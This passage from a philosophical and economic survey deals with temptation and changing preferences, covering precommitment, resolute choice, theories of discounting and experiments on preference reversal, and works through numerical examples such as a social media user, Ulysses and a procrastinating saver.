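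Even so, Selden and Wei accept that a consumer with an effectively consistent plan remains vulnerable to carefully chosen trades outside such a market. The consumer with $90 disagrees with her later self about how to divide the last $60. A dealer with no competitors could therefore charge her more than $3 in period one to lock in an equal split, although both of her selves would prefer the same split without the charge.

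## Temptation: foreseeing a change of mind, precommitting or keeping to a plan

The trader's preference reverses overnight whatever she does, but in Pettigrew's social media case the agent causes the reversal by logging on. It lasts about half an hour, after which she again prefers what she preferred at one o'clock. Most of us would call this temptation and say that she ought to log off after five minutes. Explaining why is harder, because at 1:05 she would rather stay on.

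We can put numbers on her rankings. Only the order comes from Pettigrew, and the sizes are an illustration.

| Outcome | At 1:00 | At 1:05, if she has logged on | At 1:31 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five minutes online | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| No time online | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Thirty minutes online | 0 | 10 | 0 |

### What each way of choosing gets her

With these numbers, the four ways of choosing give her the following results, where c is the cost of the app that logs her off after five minutes.

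| Way of choosing | Result | Value at 1:00 | Value at 1:05 | Value at 1:31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | thirty minutes | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | no time online | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Precommitment | five minutes, less the cost of the app | 10 − c | 5 − c | 10 − c |
| Resolute | five minutes | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The 0 in the sophisticated chooser's row is the rating she would have given if she had logged on.

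The 1:05 self likes the naive chooser's result best, but all three selves prefer the resolute chooser's result to the sophisticated chooser's, by 5 points each. Pettigrew calls foresight and the app partial solutions. Foresight lets the agent avoid the outcome she ranks last at one o'clock, and the app gets her close to the one she ranks first, but neither gets her five minutes online for free.

### What a lock is worth

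Without the app, a sophisticated chooser stays off, which is worth 5 to her. So she should install it if

10 − c > 5, that is, if c < 5.

The limit depends on what she would do without a lock. In *Self-Control, Decision Theory, and Rationality*, Bermúdez draws a decision tree in which the agent can't avoid the temptation. The agent can pay now to secure a large reward later, or wait and then choose between that reward and a smaller one that comes sooner. The social media user would be in that position if she had to log on at one o'clock to answer a message from work. Without the app, she would expect to stay for thirty minutes, which is worth 0, so she should be willing to pay anything under 10 for the app.

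She should pay less for the app if she is confident that she would log off without it. Suppose she gives herself a probability p of logging off unaided. Logging on without the app is then worth 10p to her at one o'clock. If p is no more than 1/2, staying off is at least as good, and the app is still worth up to 5. If p is above 1/2, logging on is better than staying off, and the app is worth only 10 − 10p. At p = 0.8 she should pay less than 2. A naive chooser, who is sure she will log off, won't pay anything and will spend half an hour online. The person with the most to gain from a lock may therefore be the least interested in buying one. Experiments with savings accounts can test this.

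The lock also has to be hard to remove. At 1:05 she rates thirty minutes 5 points above five minutes, so she would accept any inconvenience worth less than 5 points to get rid of the app. If she can delete it in a few seconds, she will. Bermúdez gives the examples of handing one's car keys to a friend and agreeing to forfeit money for a missed workout. Giving up the keys removes an option, whereas the forfeit leaves the option open but penalizes it. In our case, a forfeit works only if losing the money would be worse for her at 1:05 than losing 5 points. If it would be, and she has foreseen her ranking correctly, she never has to pay it.

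### Ulysses and the potential addict

Philosophers' favourite example of precommitment is Ulysses (Odysseus). As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Homer's story, Ulysses longed to hear the Sirens sing but feared that their song would lure him into danger. He had his companions tie him to the mast and told them to resist when he tried to free himself.

In his 1976 paper on changing tastes, Hammond described a potential addict who would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop. He would rather never start than become addicted, but he knows that once he starts, he will prefer to continue. Both men face the same decision tree as the social media user.

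| | Ranked first beforehand | Ranked second | Ranked last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media user | five minutes online | no time online | thirty minutes online |
| Ulysses | hears the song and sails on | never hears it | hears it and steers into danger |
| Potential addict | takes the drug and then stops | never takes it | becomes addicted |

In each case, taking the first step makes the agent rank first the outcome they had ranked last. A sophisticated chooser who cannot precommit keeps off social media, stays out of the Sirens' earshot or leaves the drug alone. Ulysses does better because he has a rope and a crew. His instruction to the crew to ignore his later orders matters as much as the rope, because without it he could have ordered them to untie him.

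The social media user returns to her old ranking at 1:31, and Ulysses presumably returns to his once he is out of earshot. But the addict's new preference may last, and then perhaps no later self will wish that he had stopped.

### Can a plan pay its way?

A resolute chooser does not precommit, but she still needs a reason to log off at 1:05. McClennen looked for one in what all her selves stand to gain. In Thoma's reconstruction of his argument (*Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, 2017), a person has reason to be resolute when keeping to a plan gives her a result that she judges, at each point in the decision, to be at least as good as the result of sophisticated choice, and better at some point. The social media user's plan more than meets this condition, because she rates five minutes online above no time online at every point, by 10 to 5 at one o'clock, by 5 to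 0 at 1:05 and by 10 to 5 at 1:31.

The 1:05 self can agree with all of this and still ask why she should log off. McClennen compares five minutes online with none, but she is already online, and the alternative now is thirty minutes. She may be grateful that the plan got her online, but she would still gain another 5 by breaking it.

Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II* explains McClennen's answer, which is that the later self isn't wholly independent of the earlier one and has an incentive to keep the earlier self's resolve when that is best for both. Jaffray's *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (2013) adds that a person's selves share some of their interests and can't hide their intentions from one another. Because intentions can't be hidden, a person can count on herself to log off only if she really will, and someone who means to stay on for half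 an hour can't get her one o'clock self to log on by pretending that she'll leave after five minutes.

That is a good argument for becoming a person who keeps to her plans, but less clearly one for logging off at 1:05, because by then her one o'clock self has already trusted her and can't take that trust back.

Selves can also cooperate without obeying the earliest one. Jaffray calls such obedience the "dictatorship of the initial Self" and considers weaker arrangements. In one, each self promises only to avoid choices that belong solely to dominated plans, which are plans that some other plan is sure to beat. He designed this for people with unusual attitudes to uncertainty, not for people whose values change. If we adapt it to the social media case by counting a plan as dominated when every self prefers another, the only plan it rules out is staying off. She then logs on and stays on for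 thirty minutes, because the 1:05 self likes that plan best. This limited cooperation could therefore leave the one o'clock self worse off than no cooperation would.

Pettigrew also mentions treating the selves as a group and pooling their preferences. If we average their ratings and give the 1:05 self a share w of the total weight, five minutes scores 10 − 5w and thirty minutes scores 10w. Five minutes scores higher if w is less than two thirds, which fits the common view that she should log off. But this method assumes that we can compare one self's points with another's, and it gives the 1:05 self no reason of her own to accept the result.

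### Gauthier's two tests

David Gauthier tried to specify which plans a rational person should keep to. On Pettigrew's reading, Gauthier requires the plan to be the one she will consider best at every time it covers. If there is such a plan, she should adopt it and carry it out.

| Plan | At 1:00 | At 1:05 |
|---|---|---|
| Log on, then log off after five minutes | best | second |
| Log on, then stay on | worst | best |
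| Stay off | second | worst |

No plan is best in both columns. If one were, the agent would hardly need to commit to it, because the later self would want to carry it out anyway.

Thoma reads Gauthier's 1994 paper *Assure and Threaten* as setting an easier test. When the time comes to act, the person asks whether she will do better by carrying out her plan than she would have done if she had never made one. If so, she should carry it out.

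Gauthier took his example from Hume. Two farmers could each use the other's help with the harvest, and A's field ripens first. Each would most like to get help without giving any, but would rather exchange help than harvest alone. Once B has helped, A will have nothing to gain by returning the favour. B foresees this and doesn't help, so both harvest alone. They would do better if A could sincerely promise to help. Gauthier argued that A can do so only if he will regard the promise as a reason to act when B's field is ripe. A person who deliberates this way gets his field harvested, so Gauthier concluded that it is rational for A to deliberate this way and to help B when the time comes, even though he would then prefer to stay at home.

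The social media user's plan passes this test. At 1:05, carrying it out is worth 5 to her. If she had made no plan, she would have stayed off, which she now rates at 0. She should therefore log off.

Thoma calls this a two-tier defence, because it judges actions by the method of deliberation behind them and judges the method by how well it serves the person's preferences. She thinks it may work for the farmers, whose preferences never change. But suppose that being rational means serving one's current preferences. At 1:05 the social media user would prefer a different method, one that let her plan at one o'clock to stay for thirty minutes and then do it. Gauthier's method would never allow that plan, because at one o'clock she rates thirty minutes at 0 and could get 5 by making no plan. So the method is best by her one o'clock preferences but not by her 1:05 preferences, and the change of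 preference that Gauthier kept out of the choice of action affects the choice of method instead.

I see no good answer to this on its own terms. A defender of Gauthier could say that an agent should judge methods by all her preferences over time, not only her present ones. Thoma replies that a person may not care about her past or future preferences, and that a rule requiring her to cater to them would no longer be a rule about pursuing her own ends.

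Gauthier and McClennen also have to accept a strange result in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia describes. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day. The money will arrive in the morning, so by the afternoon you will have nothing to gain by drinking. If you can foresee that you won't drink, you can hardly intend to. Gauthier and McClennen say that a rational person would form the plan, collect the money and then drink, which many philosophers find incredible.

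### Cooperating with someone who has changed her mind

McClennen's talk of cooperation between selves suggests a different defence, that the 1:05 self has the same sort of reason to log off as farmer A has to help B. Thoma thinks the comparison fails however we picture the selves.

If the selves are separate agents, the 1:05 self never agreed to anything. Thoma compares her to a farmer who harvests half his field, takes a break and comes back to find that his neighbour has done the rest. The neighbour may have expected help in return, but the farmer never promised any.

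If the selves are one agent at different times, that agent has changed her mind. Suppose A has promised to help B with his harvest, but B comes to dislike A and would now rather harvest alone. It would be bizarre for A to insist on helping him. Similarly, there seems to be no point in the agent doing herself a favour she no longer wants. The comparison works only if the later self is close enough to the earlier one to count the resolution as her own, but not so close that her new preferences replace the old ones, and Thoma doubts that both could be true.

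McClennen's defenders can point out that the 1:31 self, like the one o'clock self, wants the 1:05 self to log off, and that the 1:31 self hasn't yet had a chance to change her mind. But the 1:31 self made no bargain with the 1:05 self either, and has nothing to offer her.

### Just this once

Temptations tend to come back, which gives the social media user another reason to log off. Thoma notes that Gauthier, in a 1997 paper, appealed to what he called "vanishing point" preferences, which concern similar choices in the future. Even at 1:05 today, the user may want to spend only five minutes online tomorrow.

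Suppose that if she stays on today, she will stop trusting herself and stay off on all later days. She still rates those days as she did at one o'clock, so each would give her 5 instead of 10. Staying on therefore gains her 5 today but loses her 5 on every later day, and she now prefers to log off if there are two or more later days. If she thinks there is only a one in ten chance that a lapse would destroy her trust in herself, she prefers to log off only if there are more than ten.

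The calculation depends on her believing that today's choice will affect the others. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*, Holton examines this belief in a smoker who wants to quit but also wants each cigarette as it comes. To use his stronger desire to quit against his desire for this cigarette, he must believe that he will quit for good if he resists it and that he won't if he smokes it. Having resisted once may give him some grounds for the first belief, although refusing the first cigarette may be much easier than continuing to refuse. The second belief is harder to justify, since many people quit only after several failed attempts.

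Thoma objects that the tempted person would most like to make one exception, staying on today and logging off after five minutes on every other day. Only a commitment to treating similar cases alike would rule this out, and a person can pursue her ends perfectly well without one. If she believes she can't make just one exception, she has a good reason to log off. But then she most wants to log off at 1:05, so she doesn't need to be resolute.

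### The second glass and the regret that follows

In *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, Bratman (2005) imagines someone who enjoys wine at dinner and wants to work afterwards. One glass is pleasant, but a second would spoil the evening's work. Before dinner she prefers one glass to two. When someone offers her the second, she briefly prefers to have two that night, although she would still rather have one glass a night in general. She has a policy of stopping at one. Can she rationally keep to it?

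Bratman starts from the usefulness of plans. We have limited time for thinking, and we need to coordinate with other people and with ourselves on other days, so we can't reopen every question whenever we feel like it. This is a reason to keep to a settled policy by default, but not much more than that, because people base their policies on what they value. Someone who keeps to a policy when she now values something else more would ordinarily be guilty of what Bratman calls "policy worship".

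He thinks temptation is an exception because of regret. The diner knows she will be sorry later if she drinks the second glass and glad if she refuses it. A person who makes plans normally identifies with her later self, who will look back on them, so this knowledge can deprive the diner's present ranking of its usual authority.

The social media user can make the same forecast. At 1:31 she will rate five minutes at 10 and thirty minutes at 0, so she will wish she had logged off. The trader with the vouchers has no such reason to keep A on Tuesday, unless she expects to care more about the museum again. Bratman's condition explains why we side with the earlier self in cases of temptation without committing us to do so whenever values change. It also seems to be a better guide in the toxin case, since someone who has the million dollars and doesn't drink the toxin has nothing to regret.

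It does not fully answer Thoma. If the 1:05 self cares enough about how she will feel at 1:31, her ranking should already reflect that, and she should no longer prefer to stay on. If she doesn't care, it is unclear why regret she only predicts should outweigh what she wants. Regret can also be misguided, as Bratman accepts. Someone with a strict upbringing might regret every dance he goes to and still have been right to go.

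Bratman has a second argument, which doesn't depend on regret. What a person should do, given her ends, depends on which of her attitudes represent her, and he thinks these are mainly the ones that organise her life over time. The diner's policy organises many evenings, whereas her preference for a second glass concerns only this one, so the policy has the better claim to represent her. This may favour routine too much, since a single evening can matter more to someone than a policy that covers hundreds of them.

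According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bratman later moved away from the idea that a resolute person acts against her current preferences. He now suggests that she may be under rational pressure to change them. On this view, the diner who refuses the wine has brought herself to prefer refusing it.

### Leaving the question closed

Bratman's diner reopens the question when the second glass arrives. Holton's work suggests that she would do better to leave it closed.

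Holton defines a resolution as an intention that is partly meant to defeat desires the person expects to have later. He defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution because of those desires. A person who thinks he should give up meat but has never intended to may be inconsistent, but he isn't weak-willed, because he has no resolution to revise. He would be weak-willed if he repeatedly vowed to give it up and repeatedly succumbed to a steak. Revising a resolution isn't weak-willed when it is reasonable to do so. If someone resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and is desperately thirsty after one, continuing would be merely stubborn.

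People who give in to temptation have often changed their judgment of what is best by the time they act, according to the review of Holton's *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. They therefore don't fit the traditional description of weakness of will as acting against one's own judgment. This change makes reconsidering dangerous, because if the social media user asks herself at 1:05 whether she should log off, she will answer using the ranking her resolution was meant to defeat. According to *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement*, Holton holds that a resolution gives her a reason not to reconsider.

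Liberman (2016), in *Reconsidering Resolutions*, describes Holton's view that a resolution pairs an intention to do something with a second intention not to let temptation deflect the first. Liberman objects that the second intention is as open to temptation as the first. If the agent no longer wants to log off at 1:05, she may no longer want to protect her plan to log off either. *Resolution and Resolve* (2023) raises the same difficulty and adds that temptation makes the reasons for giving in especially vivid, so any further reasons for standing firm are likely to seem too weak.

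If she does reconsider, it may help to follow *Rational Resoluteness and Intrapersonal Disagreement* (2021), which proposes that a tempted person should take into account that she disagrees with her own past judgment. If a friend with the same information had reached the opposite conclusion an hour ago, that would give her some reason to doubt her own, and her earlier self's conclusion might do the same. This is good advice for a diner who has talked herself into believing that a second glass won't affect her work. It helps less if she knows exactly what the wine will do and has stopped caring about the work, because then she and her earlier self may not disagree about any fact.

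Whether people can hold out in this way is partly a question for psychologists. Holton argues that willpower is a separate faculty, not just one desire outweighing another, because keeping a resolution usually feels like a struggle. He also cites evidence that people's pulse and blood pressure rise when they act against their inclinations. Bermúdez describes an experiment in which students who had resisted chocolate chip cookies and eaten radishes instead gave up sooner on a hard geometric puzzle than students who had eaten the cookies. The experimenters concluded that willpower runs down with use, but when several laboratories later tried to replicate the effect, they found little evidence for it. People do sometimes keep their resolutions, so resolute choice is possible in at least that sense, but this doesn't settle whether they are acting against their preferences when they keep them.

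### The dead hand of the past

Pettigrew has a more general objection to resolute choice. In its simplest form, resolute choice requires a person to pick the plan she now likes best and then follow it exactly. Suppose that at eighteen she can choose a plan for her whole life. She will choose the one that best suits her values at eighteen, and she will never be free to act on different values later. Pettigrew asks why the "dead hand of the past" should have such control over her.

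McClennen's version avoids the worst of this. On his account, she should keep to a plan only if it also serves her later selves at least as well as sophisticated choice would. If she comes to want a different life at forty, and would have had one without the plan, the plan fails this test. Holton makes an exception for unreasonable resolutions, and Bratman for changes of heart that she won't regret. But each exception needs a justification other than the fact that she made a plan, and the more these exceptions determine what she should do, the less the plan itself seems to matter.

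Resolute choice conflicts with separability, the principle that what is rational depends only on what can still happen. Two women might be on social media at 1:05 with the same options, ranked in the same way. One resolved at one o'clock to leave after five minutes, and the other logged on without a plan. Separability implies that they should do the same thing. A defender of resolute choice has to say that the woman who made the resolution should log off and that the other need not.

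Promises do make this kind of difference. If two people each have $10 and one has promised hers to a friend, only she has to hand it over. But a promise gives the friend a claim that only the friend can waive, whereas the agent is the only one who can waive her own resolution, and at 1:05 she would want to.

She might care about keeping her resolutions for its own sake. The two women would then face different outcomes, because only one would be breaking a resolution, and separability would allow them to act differently. But the one who logs off would be doing what she most wanted. Holton considers this kind of explanation and suspects that the desire to be resolute would have to be so strong that it came close to a fetish.

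Giving up separability also makes decision trees harder to solve. Jaffray points out that an agent can no longer work back from the last choices, because the right choice at each point may depend on branches she has already passed. She may have to compare every possible plan as a whole, which soon becomes unmanageable in a large tree.

Defenders of resolute choice reply that their opponents can't treat separability as obvious, because it leaves the sophisticated chooser with no time online, which all her selves rank below five minutes. That is fair, but it doesn't show that the 1:05 self has a reason to log off. If she has truly stopped wanting to, none of the arguments above seems to give her one.

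### Was she ever in two minds?

Perhaps she still wants to log off at 1:05. According to what Pettigrew calls the true self approach, her true self wants only five minutes online throughout, and the urge to stay longer doesn't come from it. If she stays on, she is irrational in the ordinary sense that she fails to do what she really wants.

Thoma is sympathetic to a version of this. Our preferences between outcomes usually rest on deeper concerns, such as wanting to get some work done and wanting to be entertained, and we sometimes form an overall preference that doesn't properly reflect them all. A tempted person soon returns to her old ranking, which is some evidence that her concerns never changed and that she was briefly confused about what they supported. If so, it is rational for her to log off, by whatever means, and we don't need to appeal to plans or bargains between selves.

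Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia discusses, also think that philosophers have overstated the importance of plans. In their example, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to surf the web. One more second online will never prevent her from finishing, but enough of them will. She has to stop in time to finish, but she may stop at any acceptable moment, whether or not she chose it beforehand. This works because she wants to finish the memo all along.

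Thoma describes a special case in which a plan would still help. Suppose the social media user's deeper concerns don't settle whether five minutes or thirty is better, so either ranking represents them equally well. If she foresees that she will shift from one ranking to the other, she ends up staying off, even though both rankings put five minutes above none. She therefore has reason to pick one ranking and stick to it, much as Abraham would have done better to settle on either obeying God or staying at home.

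The true self approach has trouble explaining why we should trust the calmer, longer-lasting preference. Thoma mentions Chrisoula Andreou's example of a woman who makes a well-informed resolution to give birth without an epidural and then, in labour, asks for one. Her new preference is brief and formed under pressure, but it may represent what she truly cares about better than her resolution did. So we can't identify the true self just by asking which preference lasts longer, and if we pick the preference we approve of, we have assumed the answer.

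The approach also cannot explain why a resolution should make any difference. If staying on frustrates what the agent really wants, it does so whether or not she resolved to leave, so the two women at 1:05 are equally irrational. Holton's distinction between the meat-eater who keeps breaking his vows and the one who never made any would need some other basis.

Above all, this defence explains temptation by denying that the agent's values have changed. That may well be true when the temptation is half an hour on social media. But if a person's deeper concerns do change, Thoma's objections to the other defences apply fully to this one too, because the idea of pursuing one's ends doesn't settle which ends to have. If a police recruit has held his colleagues' values for ten years, neither he nor anyone else can dismiss them as a passing urge.

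## Savers who plan to save later: discounting and commitment accounts

People who plan to start saving next month often make the same plan again when next month comes. They seem to have changed their minds, as the social media user does when she logs on, even though their attitude to waiting may never have changed. This is possible because the same attitude can rank two starting dates differently once the earlier one has arrived.

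### Three ways to discount the future

Economists describe an attitude to waiting with a discount function D(t), the weight that a person now gives to a benefit t days away. Today's benefits have full weight, so D(0) = 1. If D(1) = 1/2, a doughnut tomorrow is worth half as much to her now as a doughnut today. To value a plan, we multiply each day's utility by its weight and add up the results:

U = u(x₀) + D(1)u(x₁) + D(2)u(x₂) + …

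| Discounting | Formula | What happens as a benefit moves further away |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | D(t) = δᵗ | It loses the same proportion of its value each day |
| Hyperbolic | D(t) = 1/(1 + kt) | It loses a large proportion at first, then smaller and smaller ones |
| Present-biased (β-δ) | D(t) = βδᵗ for every t after today | It takes one extra cut, β, when it stops being immediate |

Here k is positive, β is less than 1 and δ is at most 1.

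Callender's *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?* (2022) illustrates hyperbolic discounting with someone who hates cleaning his gutters. If the discount parameter k is 1, the job has a weight of 1 today and 1/2 tomorrow, so doing it today seems twice as bad as doing it tomorrow. The weights for days 365 and 366 are 1/366 and 1/367, so he hardly minds which of those days he does it on. But when day 365 arrives, doing the job that day seems twice as bad as doing it the next.

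Present bias produces the same kind of reversal. Suppose a woman with β = 0.7 and δ = 1 gets one unit of utility from each dollar and can have $100 on day 30 or $110 on day 31.

| When she judges | $100 on day 30 | $110 on day 31 | She prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 0.7 × 100 = 70 | 0.7 × 110 = 77 | $110 |
| Day 30 | 100 | 0.7 × 110 = 77 | $100 |

On day 0 both payments lie in the future, so β reduces both, but on day 30 β reduces only the $110. An exponential discounter compares 100 with 110δ on either day, so her preference never reverses.

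### Why next month never comes

Suppose that every month for a year the same woman can put aside $100, which will be worth $120 when she retires. Saving this month costs her 100 and gives her 0.7 × 120 = 84, a loss of 16. Saving in a later month costs her only 70, as she sees it now, and still gives her 84, a gain of 14. So every month she wants to start saving the next month.

If she is naive, she keeps expecting to start and saves nothing all year. If she is sophisticated, she knows she won't start, and she also saves nothing, because saving this month would leave her 16 worse off and wouldn't make her save in any other month.

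Yet all twelve of her monthly selves may prefer saving every month to never saving. In January she would lose 16 on that month's deposit and gain 14 on each of the other eleven. In December she would again lose 16 on that month's deposit, but each of the eleven earlier deposits would be worth 84 to her if she no longer minds the sacrifices she has already made. In that case her selves, like the Russian nobleman and his older self, each do what suits them best and all end up worse off than if they had saved every month.

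If she foresees this in January, she should be willing to pay up to 11 × $14 = $154 for a lock that forces her to save from February on.

### Which discounting keeps plans consistent

Strotz also worked out which consumers will keep to their original plans. At time τ, a consumer in his model ranks her possible plans by

Φ = ∫ λ(t − τ) u[C(t), t] dt,

where C(t) is what she consumes at time t, u is the utility it gives her then, and λ is her discount function, with λ(0) = 1. Her best plan spreads her fixed stock of goods so that a little more consumption would have the same discounted value at every date.

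As time passes, she will stay with that plan only if the relative weights of any two future dates stay the same. So for any gap h between two dates, λ(x + h)/λ(x) must not depend on x, the distance to the nearer one. Setting x to 0 shows that the ratio must equal λ(h), which gives

λ(x + h) = λ(x)λ(h).

The only continuous discount functions that satisfy this have the form λ(t) = kᵗ, so only exponential discounting keeps her plans consistent in this model. This includes k = 1, which means not discounting.

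The result requires that the discount depend only on how far away a date is, that the utility of consuming something on a given date not change as the date approaches, and that the saver learn nothing that changes her circumstances. Strotz allowed for someone who wants champagne on his birthday and cares much less about it the day after. That preference is part of the utility function u, because it concerns a particular date.

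A saver can also tie discount rates to particular dates. Callender discusses the economist Eric Rasmusen's point that someone could discount at 5 per cent a year during the 2030s and at 10 per cent during the 2040s without ever reversing a preference. Her discounting isn't exponential, but she applies the same rate to 2045 whether she is planning in 2030 or in 2044. Her preferences could reverse if she applied one rate to the next ten years and another to the years after that, because the rate for 2045 would then change as that year got closer.

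### Has the saver changed her values?

In one sense the saver's values have not changed, because she always gives full weight to the present and 70 per cent to everything later. But in January she wants to save in June, and when June comes she no longer wants to, though she has learned nothing new about June or retirement.

Both descriptions are true, because "now" refers to a different date each time she uses it. Two parents who each put their own children first have the same attitude, yet they will disagree about which child should get the last place at a school. The saver's monthly selves disagree in the same way. Selden and Wei treat present bias as a case of changing tastes. This makes sense for solving a decision tree, since backward induction requires only each self's ranking of the outcomes.

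The difference matters more when we ask which self should get her way. The June self wants to save in July and, if she saved in May, is glad she did. She objects only to making the sacrifice herself, and none of her other selves shares that objection. The police officer and the recruit he once was, by contrast, disagree about how to live, and neither can win the argument by pointing out that the other wants a special exemption.

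### Callender's challenge

Many economists take Strotz's result to show that only exponential discounting is rational. Callender, in *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, replies that other ways of discounting are often rational, and that most of the experiments thought to show that people are inconsistent don't. He distinguishes three conditions, which we can illustrate with the choice between $100 and $110 a day later.

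| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Stationarity | Judging today, she makes the same choice whether the $100 would come today or in a year |
| Consistency | She ranks two payments with fixed dates in the same way as the dates approach |
| Invariance | Her choice between $100 today and $110 tomorrow doesn't depend on what today's date is |

Yoram Halevy showed in 2015 that any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. Most experimenters question people on a single day and find that they violate stationarity. But someone who prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, and $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, hasn't reversed any preference. She will reverse one only if, 30 days later, she is still as impatient as she is today.

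Callender cites a study in rural Nigeria by Janssens, Kramer and Swart, who questioned the same people twice. Of these people, 43.4 per cent violated consistency, but only about half of that group also violated stationarity. Violations of invariance were the most common. People who were inconsistent without violating stationarity tended to be short of cash after unexpected losses of income. Someone whose income has just fallen may have good reason to want money sooner.

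Callender thinks the best case for exponential discounting combines two claims. People should be consistent, because others can exploit them if they aren't, and they should satisfy invariance, because a date doesn't matter in itself. Together these imply stationarity, which implies exponential discounting under some standard assumptions about utility. In *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting* (2023), Callender also derives stationarity from premises suggested by the view that location in time has no importance of its own.

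He rejects both claims. To exploit a person's inconsistency, someone has to know when she'll change her mind and what she'll pay then, and few of us meet anyone who knows this. A later self also doesn't generally have to want what an earlier self wanted. If a man said he had bought a bright orange car because he wanted one ten years ago, we would find him strange, not admirably rational.

Callender argues against invariance on the grounds that we can hardly separate time from what happens in it. He once had a car so unreliable that he never filled the tank, because he didn't expect the car to outlast the petrol. We discount for ageing and death in much the same way. Defenders of invariance say these are reasons to care about ageing and death, not about dates. Callender answers that if we take away all such factors, we are left with a person so unlike us that we can learn little about our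 own preferences from hers. Smartt (2022) thinks Callender has not given enough reason to reject the principle that a mere date shouldn't matter.

Callender's criticism of the experiments seems right, but his defence of non-exponential discounting does less to justify the saver's change of plan. One reason he gives for discounting hyperbolically is that the future may be hazardous. Suppose a promised payment has a constant but unknown chance per day of falling through. If a person's uncertainty about that chance follows an exponential distribution with mean k, she should think the payment has a probability of 1/(1 + kt) of surviving for t days, which is the hyperbolic formula. But if the payment is still on offer after thirty days, she has learned that the risk is probably low. She becomes more patient, by just enough to leave her ranking of the two payments unchanged. So the hazard can explain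 her answers on day 0, but she would need some further reason to go back on her plan on day 30.

Some philosophers justify discounting by saying that people are less closely connected to their distant future selves than to their nearer ones. *Rationality and Future Discounting* argues that the standard version of this argument supports only a form of discounting that lets others exploit the discounter. In *‘Pure’ Time Preferences Are Irrelevant to the Debate over Time Bias*, Greene accepts Callender's claim that discounting, if permissible, needn't be exponential. But people who think that location in time never matters reject every kind of discounting, so Callender's arguments don't apply to their standard.

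A more surprising defence of inconsistency comes from Galperti and Strulovici (2013), in *The Logical Consistency of Time Inconsistency*. They argue that a person who looks ahead should care about her overall well-being on later days, not just her pleasures on those days, and that anyone who does so will be time-inconsistent. A simple example shows why. Let W₀ be her well-being today, and suppose it depends on today's pleasure u₀ and on her well-being on each later day:

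W₀ = u₀ + qW₁ + q²W₂ + q³W₃ + …

The pleasure of day 2 counts once through W₂ and again through W₁, because on day 1 she will be looking forward to it. Its total weight is therefore 2q². By the same reasoning, the pleasure of day 3 has a weight of 4q³, and in general the weight is ½(2q)ᵗ. This is β-δ discounting with β = 1/2 and δ = 2q. She is biased towards present pleasures even though she discounts her later selves' well-being at a constant rate. Caring about her future in this way does not seem irrational, though she may need a commitment account as much as anyone else.

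### Pain that is over

Most of us also care less about pains once they are past. Derek Parfit imagined a patient who wakes in hospital with no memory of the previous day. The patient has either already had a long, painful operation or will soon have a shorter one, and many people in his position would hope they had already had the long one. Philosophers call this preference a bias towards the future. *Pure and Impure Time Preferences* reports that preferences about the past vary more from person to person than philosophers had assumed.

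Tom Dougherty (2011), in *On Whether to Prefer Pain to Pass*, argued that this bias can lead a person to make choices that are certain to leave her with more pain. In a version of his example, a patient has an even chance of being on either of two courses of surgery. The early course involves four hours of pain on Tuesday and one on Thursday, and the late course involves three hours on Thursday. A drug will make her forget Tuesday, so on Wednesday she still won't know which course she is on. She is also risk-averse, so she will accept slightly more pain on average to make the worse possibility less bad.

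| | Early course: Tuesday + Thursday | Late course: Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| No pills | 4 h + 1 h | 3 h |
| Monday's pill only | 4 h + 31 min | 3 h 30 min |
| Both pills | 4 h + 1 h 1 min | 3 h 1 min |

On Monday the early course looks worse, so she takes a pill that shortens it by 29 minutes and lengthens the late course by 30. By Wednesday any pain from Tuesday is over and the late course looks worse, so she takes a pill that shortens that one by 29 minutes and lengthens the early one by 30. Whichever course she is on, she suffers an extra minute. Foreseeing this doesn't help, because if she refused Monday's pill, she would still take Wednesday's. She would then face five and a half hours of pain in total on the early course or about two and a half on the late one, which on Monday she likes even less than taking both pills.

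In *Against Time Bias*, Preston Greene and Meghan Sullivan (2015) consider someone who has future bias and also wants to avoid regret. Suppose she can have a superb dinner on Monday or a mediocre one on Friday. If she chooses Monday, then by Tuesday the superb dinner will be over and she will wish she still had the mediocre one to come. To avoid that regret, she chooses the mediocre dinner. Greene and Sullivan conclude that future bias is irrational, although one could equally fault her for choosing a dinner to avoid that kind of regret.

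### What a broken plan can show

In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen asked people to choose a snack for the following week, then unexpectedly let them choose again a week later. About half chose a healthy snack in advance, but only about 20 per cent did on the day. Researchers often cite this as a standard example of preference reversal.

Strack and Taubinsky (2021), in *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency*, show that perfectly consistent people could have produced the same figures. Suppose that on the day each person has a one in five chance of feeling gorged. If she does, she'll like the healthy snack better by 5 points, and otherwise she'll like the unhealthy one better by 1. Someone who doesn't yet know how she will feel should choose the healthy snack, because

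0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2,

which is above zero. If 38 per cent of people don't know and the rest do, about half choose the healthy snack in advance. On the day only the gorged 20 per cent want it. About 30 per cent of people switch to the unhealthy snack and nobody switches the other way, yet nobody's values have changed. Like the rollercoaster rider, they want the same thing throughout, and their bodies determine which snack provides it.

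Strack and Taubinsky prove that this problem is general. Their main theorem covers options along a line, such as the share of a job to do today, where a person likes an option less the further it is from her favourite. If we know her full ranking in advance, her choices rule out consistency only when she ranks some pair of options one way beforehand and the opposite way every time she chooses later. Strack and Taubinsky know of no study of revised choices that found such a pattern.

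More detailed measurements don't necessarily help. Strack and Taubinsky consider people who plan to do half of a task in the first of two periods but do 45 per cent on average when the time comes. The same figures imply a β anywhere from 0.15 (an extreme bias towards the present) to 8.17 (an extreme bias towards later periods), depending on what we assume about how fast the work gets harder, how its difficulty varies and when people find this out.

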